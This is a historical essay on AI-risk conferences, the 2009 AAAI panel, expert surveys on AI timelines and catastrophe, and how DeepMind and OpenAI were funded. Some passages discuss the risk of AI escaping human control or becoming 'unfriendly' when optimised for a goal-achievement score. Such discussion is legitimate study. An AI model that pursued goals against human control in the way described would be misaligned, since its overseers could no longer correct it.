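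AI researchers had thought about losing control of machines long before the singularity conferences. In about 1972, more than twenty years before Extro 1, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". The next such poll seems to have been the one at Dartmouth.

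### The AGI conferences

By 2006 most AI researchers worked on specific problems, such as recognising speech, and treated general intelligence as a distant ideal. Ben Goertzel, who had spoken at Accelerating Change in 2003, wanted to make it a practical goal again. In May 2006, a week after the first Singularity Summit, he held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, for people who were trying to build AGI. A regular conference series followed, starting with AGI-08 in Memphis in March 2008, where Steve Omohundro presented his paper on the drives of self-improving machines.

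A questionnaire at AGI-09, held in the Washington area in March 2009, gives some idea of who attended. Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology companies, two worked for large corporations, and the other two were an administrator and a patent lawyer. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. The AGI conferences were much smaller (the 2012 meeting in Oxford had about 110 participants) than the Singularity Summit, which drew about 800 people to New York later in 2009. Most people at the Summit had come to listen, while many at the AGI conferences had their own systems to present.

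The two series shared some speakers and some worries, though the researchers at the AGI Conference kept trying to build AGI. The conference's *Conference Schedule* for 9 March 2009 lists three talks in a row on ethics. The logician Selmer Bringsjord gave "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". Goertzel asked whether "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch the powerful, was the best path to an ethical AGI. Mark Waser spoke on ethics for machines that improve themselves. The rest of the afternoon was about how to make progress towards AGI and why earlier projects had failed.

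But they had little standing in the wider field. A private meeting in California two weeks earlier was a better indication of what leading AI researchers thought of the singularity.

### Why Horvitz convened a panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the main American association of AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 he commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. Another member, Sebastian Thrun, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the panel.

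The members conferred by e-mail and telephone for several months and then met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February 2009, a weekend, and has a group photograph of 19 people. A newspaper report gave the date as 25 February, probably by mistake.

Horvitz explained his reasons in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He said that AI researchers would have to make some statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He also said that "technologists are replacing religion," a change he dated to the previous five to eight years. He compared their ideas to the Rapture, as the movement's critics often did.

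The panel's terms of reference cite I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge on the singularity. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) named Kurzweil as the best-known advocate of the utopian view. They also wrote that some members saw a growing sense of urgency among non-experts, and they gave Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as examples.

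The panel gave the singularity movement as one of the reasons it was formed. This is strong evidence of influence, because the panelists disliked that influence and had no motive to exaggerate it. But they named Kurzweil's bestselling book, Vinge's writings and public anxiety in general. They did not mention the Singularity Summits, only three of which had taken place by the time they met. Kurzweil's book probably had the most influence.

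### What the panel concluded

Horvitz divided the members into three groups:

- **Pace, concerns and control**, under David McAllester, considered popular hopes and fears, including the intelligence explosion.
- **Disruptive advances**, under Milind Tambe, considered their nature and timing and concentrated on problems likely to arise fairly soon.
- **Ethical and legal challenges**, under David Waltz, considered such questions as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw.

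Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems that researchers could act on.

The interim report does not explain why the scientists felt comfortable. The closest it comes to an argument is a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting of molecular biologists, who had just learned to move genes between organisms and had halted some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI, by contrast, was a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" whose own researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to think that an intelligence explosion was not close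 in 2009, but it has little bearing on Good's argument that one would follow once machines could do AI research.

Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to distinguish its possible forms, so that people could judge how likely each was. This was good advice, but it was hard to reconcile with a campaign to reassure the public, since a group that has not yet clearly defined an event can hardly be sure that it is improbable. Horvitz and Selman said that a final report would follow, and *The New York Times* expected it by the end of 2009. AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' report and some slides.

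The panel was more specific about the research it wanted. Despite their scepticism, the members agreed that people needed better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, so as to minimise surprises. They also recommended research on:

- protecting people's privacy, partly with AI's own methods
- handing control smoothly between a person and a machine
- machines that can explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are
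- defences against criminals and hostile governments who might use AI, for instance in malware that studies its victims over a long period
- people's reactions to machines that simulate feelings they do not have

Several of these became large areas of research. The members also worried about criminals using a speech synthesiser that could pass for human, and fraud with cloned voices is now common. They foresaw the misuse of AI much better than they explained why it would stay under control.

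At least one member came away with a different view. Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that he had arrived very optimistic and thinking Kurzweil and Bill Joy were "far off" in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collected on people's lives. Talk of superintelligence had prompted the meeting, but Mitchell left worried about privacy, which is more or less the shift in concern that McAllester's group hoped to see in the public.

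The newspaper article gave readers a different impression. It reported that the researchers mostly discounted superintelligence, but its headline was about machines outsmarting people, and its first caption included the question of whether a robot that could plug itself in was "servant now, master later". Ten days earlier, six members of the panel had presented its work in a one-hour session at IJCAI, the main international AI conference. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) describes that session in much drier terms.

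The report also reached the people the panel was answering when the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted it, with a commentary, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012). The commentator agreed with the panel about collaboration between people and machines, and called better software and hardware for it the most important measure of all, but saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

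### How the mood changed

Selman later explained in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel's members thought the subject needed careful study but was not very urgent. The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed to them too alarmist, perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, many AI researchers felt differently.

Selman said the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Robots could not really see or hear, and even Stanley, Thrun's prize-winning car, had in Selman's words driven around "blind" in 2005. Neural networks changed this once researchers had several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers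 had moved away from neural networks. The panel's members had relied on their own sense of how fast their field was progressing, which proved wrong within a few years.

According to this account, a technical result changed their minds. Speakers at the summits had been arguing for concern since 2006, but Selman did not credit the summits with the change.

The panel left Horvitz feeling that one study could not settle so many questions, so early in 2014 he proposed to Stanford University a programme that would report on AI and society every five years for a century. Stanford accepted in June. The founding memo, Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 18 topics, including loss of control. The 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public how unlikely such an outcome was, but Horvitz now asked what research would help people to understand and address "the rise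 of a dangerous superintelligence". He still wrote that delays in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, led to deaths, and that this harm would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He also worried that premature fear might slow research. But he thought that people's anxieties should be answered through study, even if they were unwarranted.

By then the people missing from Asilomar had begun to appear at mainstream AI conferences. At IJCAI in August 2013, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired a 90-minute panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?". The speakers were Thrun, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, and Anders Sandberg, who had attended the first TransVision as a student and now worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. They kept their slides to ten minutes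 each, which left about 45 minutes for an argument that Bryson (2013) described in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* as "intense but cordial".

### The Oxford conferences

Sandberg's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had taken some years to start working on AI. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from the technology writer James Martin. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, according to the institute's own history, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Its first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement, because the European Union was paying for that.

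The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008 and brought out a book of essays on the subject the same year. On the conference website, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers asked what the biggest threats to civilisation were and whether the human species would survive the century. AI was one of several dangers on the programme, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Sandberg calls the event an important milestone in building an academic community around such risks. He may be generous, because he helped to build that community, but the conference did present AI to specialists in other disasters, which no summit had tried to do.

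The Winter Intelligence conference of January 2011 was the institute's first meeting explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk, and participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, more than three years before publication. Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to about this time, but Bostrom's own turn came earlier. In 2009 he had begun a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. The conference was therefore a result of his existing interest in AI and a way to test the manuscript.

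In December 2012 the institute hosted that year's AGI conference and held its own conference on the impacts of AGI alongside it. Only seven of the 111 participants came solely for the discussion of impacts, so people who worried about AGI could address people trying to build it, which they had rarely been able to do before. The philosopher Vincent Müller, who did much of the organising, brought his conference on the philosophy and theory of AI to Oxford in September 2013, with Russell as the keynote speaker.

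Bostrom and his colleagues also used the meetings to collect forecasts. A form at a conference is harder to ignore than an e-mail from a stranger, and the people there have thought about the question. Both advantages have drawbacks, which show in the results.

### Forecasts from three meetings

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of the participants in Oxford, who gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for two of these disasters.

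| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The respondents thought AI less likely than nanotechnology to kill a million people, but just as likely to kill everyone. Their median estimates were the same for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing human extinction, which suggests they expected few survivors if a superintelligence turned against people at all. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent, while the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, had assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. The respondents were attending a four-day conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably inclined to consider catastrophes likely.

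*How long until human-level AI?* (2011), by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09. It asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school exam, passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for human), doing research worthy of a Nobel prize and becoming superhuman. The median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The dates for an even chance were 2030 for the third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-level research. The response rate is unknown, and the answers were not anonymous.

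The respondents disagreed about the order in which machines would reach the milestones. One thought passing the Turing test would be harder than winning a Nobel prize, because the machine would also have to imitate human irrationality. Another said that progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without having a child's intelligence, which is roughly how critics saw language models a decade later. Four put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60 per cent, whether an open-source project, the American military or a private company built the first machine to pass the Turing test.

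Most respondents also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would speed up progress much. (Some copies misprint the figure as $1 billion.) They expected breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated people and feared that big money would corrupt the field. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a summary for *h+ Magazine*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) thought this view was sincere, since the respondents would have gained most from such funding. But the view was probably wrong, because the language models of the 2020s needed enormous spending on computing power.

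The three men concluded that the belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe. A survey of an AGI conference cannot establish that, because its respondents are not typical of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by a research group that collects AI forecasts, points out that people who work towards AGI have probably been selected for optimism about when it will arrive. Someone who expects it to take two hundred years will usually choose a different speciality.

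In January 2011 the organisers of Winter Intelligence handed out a form that defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. The median dates for the arrival of such a machine were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance. Two respondents thought it would never arrive.

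Many respondents gave high probabilities to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" consequences. The same respondents expected an extreme outcome but did not know whether it would be good or bad. They were also cautious about the near future. The median respondent gave IBM's computer Watson a 64.5 per cent chance of beating the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it won a month later. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results very cautiously because they came from a small, self-selected group.

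### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom tried to improve on earlier surveys in 2012 and 2013 by asking four groups the same questions. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This standard is easier to meet than human-level performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have linked the survey to particular camps.

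They asked by what years respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming no major disruption to science. They then asked how likely machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions were to follow within two years and within thirty, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. In the table below, the dates and superintelligence figures are medians, and the last column gives averages.

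| Group | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of high-level AI by | Superintelligence within 30 years of that | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
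| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Across all respondents, the median date was 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. The median probability of superintelligence within two years was 10 per cent.

People usually quote the bottom row, but it is the least informative. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and attendees of those conferences supplied two thirds of all replies. Attendees of the AGI conferences alone supplied 42 per cent. The combined figures therefore lean towards the views of people who were already interested enough in general AI to travel to Oxford for it.

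The choice of group made little difference to the predicted date of high-level AI, on which the four groups differ by only ten years. They disagree much more about what happens next. The AGI participants thought superintelligence within thirty years nearly certain, while the most-cited researchers thought it about as likely as not. The AGI participants also thought an existential catastrophe three times as likely. The survey's 18 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore mostly reflects the views of conference-goers rather than of experts in general. The two groups drawn from the AI profession gave 6 and 8 per cent, which is still high for the end of humanity.

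Low response was a problem even among the eminent researchers, as 71 of the 100 did not answer. The 29 who did gave the worst outcome an average probability of 8 per cent. If the others would all have said zero, the average for the whole hundred would be about 2 per cent. If they would all have said 20 per cent, it would be between 16 and 17 per cent. The replies alone cannot show which figure is closer to the true average.

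Müller and Bostrom knew that sceptics might have stayed away from their survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part. He told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", since all talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To see whether other non-respondents shared his view, they picked 28 from two of the groups and pressed them by personal e-mail. Only three answered, and the two eminent researchers among them expected high-level AI sooner than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no support for the worry that sceptics had stayed away, but three replies are too few to rule it out.

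A smaller flaw is that the averages leave out "never" answers, which respondents could tick instead of giving a year. This makes the forecasts look more confident than they were. Twenty-eight people, or 16.5 per cent, ticked "never" for the 90 per cent date. Counting their answers as later than any year would push the median beyond 2075.

The respondents also chose the kinds of research that might contribute most to high-level AI. The top choices were cognitive science, with 48 per cent, and neural networks, with 40 per cent. Nearly half of the AGI participants picked whole brain emulation (a detailed copy of a brain in software), but none of the most-cited researchers did. Selman, the co-chair of the Asilomar panel, was among the respondents whose comments appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. He called recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

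Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts consider superintelligence likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad, and that this is reason enough to study it. They also argued, more modestly, that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would halt or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on who answered the survey.

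It also does not require experts to be good at forecasting, and they may not be. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' dates for AI contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. The known error in their data weakens this comparison, but they also argued, independently of the data, that the task does not suit expert judgement. Someone who predicts AI for 2045 cannot check the forecast the next day and learn from it, as a weather forecaster can.

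### The larger surveys since then

Later surveyors wrote to everyone who had published at the big machine-learning conferences instead of relying on the guests at one meeting, which removes the bias towards people with a special interest in AGI. AI Impacts lists a 2022 survey with 461 answers on the date of human-level AI and a 2023 survey with 1,714, drawn from five conferences and a journal. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2060 in the first survey and 2047 in the second, which came after the release of ChatGPT. The date for a 10 per cent chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

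The 2023 median is close to the 2050 that the most-cited researchers gave a decade earlier, but the 2023 question was stricter because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Expert opinion has therefore probably moved towards earlier dates, though it has not become more certain. The 2023 respondents did not put the chance at 90 per cent until 2186, more than a century later than the most-cited researchers did.

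Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, a lower rate than in three of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, so a larger sample has not solved the problem of researchers not replying. The answers are also three years old.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than any difference between groups did. The 2023 surveyors asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two should have been about the same because occupations are made up of tasks.

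## 2010 to 2015: DeepMind, its investors and the funders of AI safety

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's co-founders, met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Hassabis spoke at Oxford's Winter Intelligence conference the following January, when the company was only a few months old. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a year later Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI, largely to compete with it. Of all the singularity conferences, the 2010 summit has the strongest claim to have affected how AI developed. Several accounts record the introduction to Thiel, but how far the later events depended on it is much less clear.

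### Two researchers with a plan

Legg had known about Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas since 2000, when he heard Yudkowsky speak at Ben Goertzel's AI company. He later did his doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimally intelligent machine. After finishing it in 2008, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*. He then joined the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where Hassabis also worked.

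Hassabis had come to AI through games. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told his story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. At about 12 Hassabis was the second-best chess player of his age in the world, and at about 16 he wrote the software for *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold more than five million copies. His first company, which made games that used early AI, failed because he demanded too much of his engineers. In 2005 he decided to work on AGI and took a doctorate in neuroscience, since he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain" as a guide.

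### What Legg and Hassabis argued

Legg's and Hassabis's talks did not fit the summit's theme. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, had announced a shift towards neuroscience, bioscience and "intelligence amplification". The Foresight Institute's *Join us at Singularity Summit Aug 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* called intelligence amplification the other route to the singularity. Legg and Hassabis instead wanted to build intelligent machines. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists their talks as "Universal measures of intelligence" and "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI".

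Legg's subject was how to tell whether a machine is becoming more intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, had defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

Intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

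An environment can be any task that a computer could simulate and that rewards the agent for doing well. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. A perfect V in the more complex environment therefore adds no more to the score than raising V by 0.001 in the simpler one. Complex environments can far outnumber simple ones, which partly makes up for their lower weights.

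Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. In his talk, Legg presented a practical approximation, which he called an "algorithmic IQ" test. *Quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), a blog post by an audience member, called the talk the most interesting of the summit. Legg had run a simplified version of AIXI on more than a thousand environments. He had some confidence in his selection because different subsets gave similar results, and a person who tried a few environments found some easy, some very hard and some incomprehensible.

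The blogger wanted to know more about the environments, since they might favour the kind of program Legg was testing. He also thought that if the best program's score on a good test rose steadily from year to year, people could estimate when it would pass the human score and prepare for it. But a developer could also use the score to breed programs, by keeping the best performers and varying them. The blogger thought that with enough computing power, this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans". The formula doesn't protect against this because it measures how well an agent achieves goals, whatever the goals are.

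Hassabis described his approach two days before his talk, in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). Traditional AI researchers had ignored the brain, and other projects were trying to copy its wiring in detail. He thought copying the wiring would take at least 50 years to produce AGI. He proposed to identify the brain's algorithms and write them in whatever form suited a computer.

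Hassabis said the main gap was between perception and concepts. Programs were getting better at recognising what was in a picture, but nobody had a good way for a machine to learn a concept such as "city" from that kind of input. Large neural networks have since gone a long way towards closing this gap by learning from huge amounts of text and images. Hassabis had picked an important problem, but few of the methods used in these networks came from brain scans, where he had looked for the answer.

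### How they met Thiel

Hassabis and Legg accepted the invitation to speak partly because they hoped to meet Thiel, who had helped found the summit. Hassabis had heard that California had "real venture capitalists", unlike the one in London who had offered him a job as a currency trader over lunch.

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and talked about chess without mentioning his company. Hassabis said the game was all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel, a strong player himself, invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

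Legg and Yudkowsky are absent from that version but appear in *Book Review*, a summary of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) in the newsletter Millicosm. In this account, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Two books by journalists, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), place the first conversation with Thiel at his home in San Francisco instead of at the summit.

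The conflicting accounts of the venue may refer to the same place, because Thiel had lent an apartment for the summit's opening reception. If the men met there, one guest could remember meeting at the summit and another at Thiel's.

It matters more whether Yudkowsky made the introduction. He could have done so by e-mail, because he had known Thiel since 2005 and Legg already knew Yudkowsky's work. But if Hassabis approached Thiel on his own at a party, he needed the party to meet him. All these accounts date from long after the event. Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis is such a good storyteller that colleagues at his first company called him "the Jedi", so the chess story may have been embellished over the years.

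The usual figure for the investment is $2.25 million, 18 times what Thiel had given the Singularity Institute in 2007. Mallaby rounds it to $2 million and says it bought half of DeepMind, which would value the company at a little over $4 million.

Thiel may not deserve all the credit for the decision to invest in DeepMind. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) summarises an interview in which Mallaby said that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel did not believe in investing by committee and gave his partners a lot of freedom. If this is right, the summit got DeepMind a hearing with Thiel, and Nosek did much to secure the investment.

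### From Thiel to Musk, Google and OpenAI

Mallaby says Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded both. Musk told Hassabis that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was the most important project in the world, since people could go to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

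He invested in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, the boast may have played an important part in prompting Google to buy the company. But Page also had his own reasons to be interested, because his father had been an academic who worked on early AI.

By then DeepMind needed a buyer. Founders Fund had stopped investing, and accounts differ on why. According to the LessWrong review's summary, Thiel decided by late 2012 that AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. At the book launch, Mallaby agreed with an interviewer who said that Thiel's partners had lost faith, and added that DeepMind had no product to show them. Hassabis also disliked spending his time raising money.

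Google, Facebook and Musk all made offers for DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, but when Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by praising augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those as about AI. Hassabis pointed out to Musk that Musk did not have enough computing power. Google did, and it bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million (about $650 million).

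Musk remained bitter about this. He had also quarrelled with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In 2015 Musk and Altman founded OpenAI as a non-profit alternative to Google and promised to share AI with everyone. According to Mallaby's book, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans as guests at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, and Hassabis believed they used what they learned to double-cross him.

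The steps in this story rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The summit led to the meeting with Thiel | The accounts agree on this, though they rely on memories | Documented |
| The meeting led to the investment | Hassabis made his pitch the next day, and Nosek supported it | Documented, but the division of credit is unclear |
| The investment led Musk to DeepMind | Mallaby says the men met because Thiel had funded both | Documented by one author |
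| Musk's boast led Google to DeepMind | Musk told Page about his investment | Partly inferred |
| Google's purchase led to OpenAI | Musk had lost the bidding and wanted a rival to Google | Documented |
| OpenAI would not exist without the summit | Only the five steps above | Inferred |

The last row is less certain than the first, though people who tell the story as a single chain tend to treat them as equally certain. If each of the five earlier steps had an 80 per cent chance of depending on the one before it, the chance that OpenAI's existence depended on the summit would be only about a third. The 80 per cent figure is invented to illustrate how quickly confidence should fall along a chain of likely steps.

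### How Tallinn came to fund work on AI risk

The investment fund of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer, joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds. It ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $6.5 million at Google's price. Tallinn took no part in the first round, and he has corrected accounts that he and Thiel funded DeepMind from the start.

Tallinn became interested in AI risk by reading Yudkowsky's essays, which he came across in 2009. He wrote to Yudkowsky and arranged to meet him in California. He was already a donor to the Singularity Institute when he first spoke at a summit.

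In 2011 Tallinn happened to share a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. The meeting led them to found the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Musk paid for its first safety grants in 2015.

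Thiel, Tallinn and Musk therefore all put money into both DeepMind and organisations that worried about AI. This overlap is unsurprising, because few rich people in those years thought that machines might soon become more intelligent than people, and those who did had reason both to fear such machines and to want a share in them.

### Did Yudkowsky and Thiel launch the AI boom?

In 2025 *Wired* published an extract from Hagey's book and claimed in the headline that Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky had launched the AI revolution. Altman had made a similar claim on Twitter in February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up AGI by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to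 stop.

The claim is too strong, because the boom depended on technical advances that had nothing to do with either man. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto, one of them Ilya Sutskever, built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Google already had its own neural network team. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. None of this work depended on DeepMind or involved the Singularity Institute.

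There is a stronger case that Yudkowsky and Thiel influenced which companies led the boom. DeepMind made AI famous in 2016 when its program beat a leading Go player. But by the time OpenAI, whose chief scientist was Sutskever, released ChatGPT in late 2022, DeepMind had fallen behind in language models. According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind had underestimated around 2019 how much could be gained by making models larger, and Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. The taste for elegant, brain-inspired algorithms that Hassabis brought to the summit may have been partly to blame.

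Mallaby reports in his book that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Anthropic did have such a product, so some company would probably have released a public chatbot soon anyway. But former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed. Google's work on transformers is better evidence.

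### DeepMind without the summit

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose product was more than ten years away. That is the best argument that the summit made a difference. His example of the London investor is weaker evidence, because that lunch took place in the 1990s, when Hassabis was starting his first company.

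DeepMind would probably have found money anyway. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens and had founded a company before. He had also earned a good deal from *Theme Park*, and that money might have paid for a small start. Legg could have reached Thiel through Yudkowsky without giving a talk. If Thiel really found AI too mainstream by late 2012, other investors had become interested within about two years of the summit. The LessWrong reviewer found Thiel's judgement bizarre for 2012, and AI was not yet a popular investment. But the success of neural networks that autumn would have made Hassabis's pitch much easier.

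Without the summit, DeepMind would probably have started about as early with less money, or up to two or three years later. Such a delay could have mattered a great deal, because by 2014 DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari video games, a strong team and several rich companies competing to buy it. If it had started in 2012, Google might have relied on its own researchers, and Musk would not have resented losing a bid for DeepMind. The summit probably had little effect on whether powerful AI arrived, but it may well have changed who built and controlled it.

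### What the institute got for its introduction

The charity, which warned of superintelligence, had thus introduced its own patron to the founders of DeepMind, who were trying to build it. But Yudkowsky and Hassabis both thought that human-level AI was possible and would be the most important invention in history. That belief was a reason to fund safety research or to invest in an AI company, so a conference for people who held it was bound to attract both donors and investors.

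The institute could also hope that DeepMind would be more careful than its competitors. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI the greatest risk to humanity this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, pressed Google harder than his colleagues did to accept an ethics and safety board. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", but he shared its view that a "singleton", a single project with no rivals, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded research centre to build AI without haste.

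This plan lasted about five years, and it could work only if there was one project. DeepMind's early lead and its sale to Google gave Musk and Altman a reason to start a rival, and they too said they were protecting humanity. Mallaby remarked that every early AI company began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. Their good intentions did not prevent a race, because each group trusted itself more than the others. The result resembled the race between two states that Vernor Vinge had imagined in 1998.

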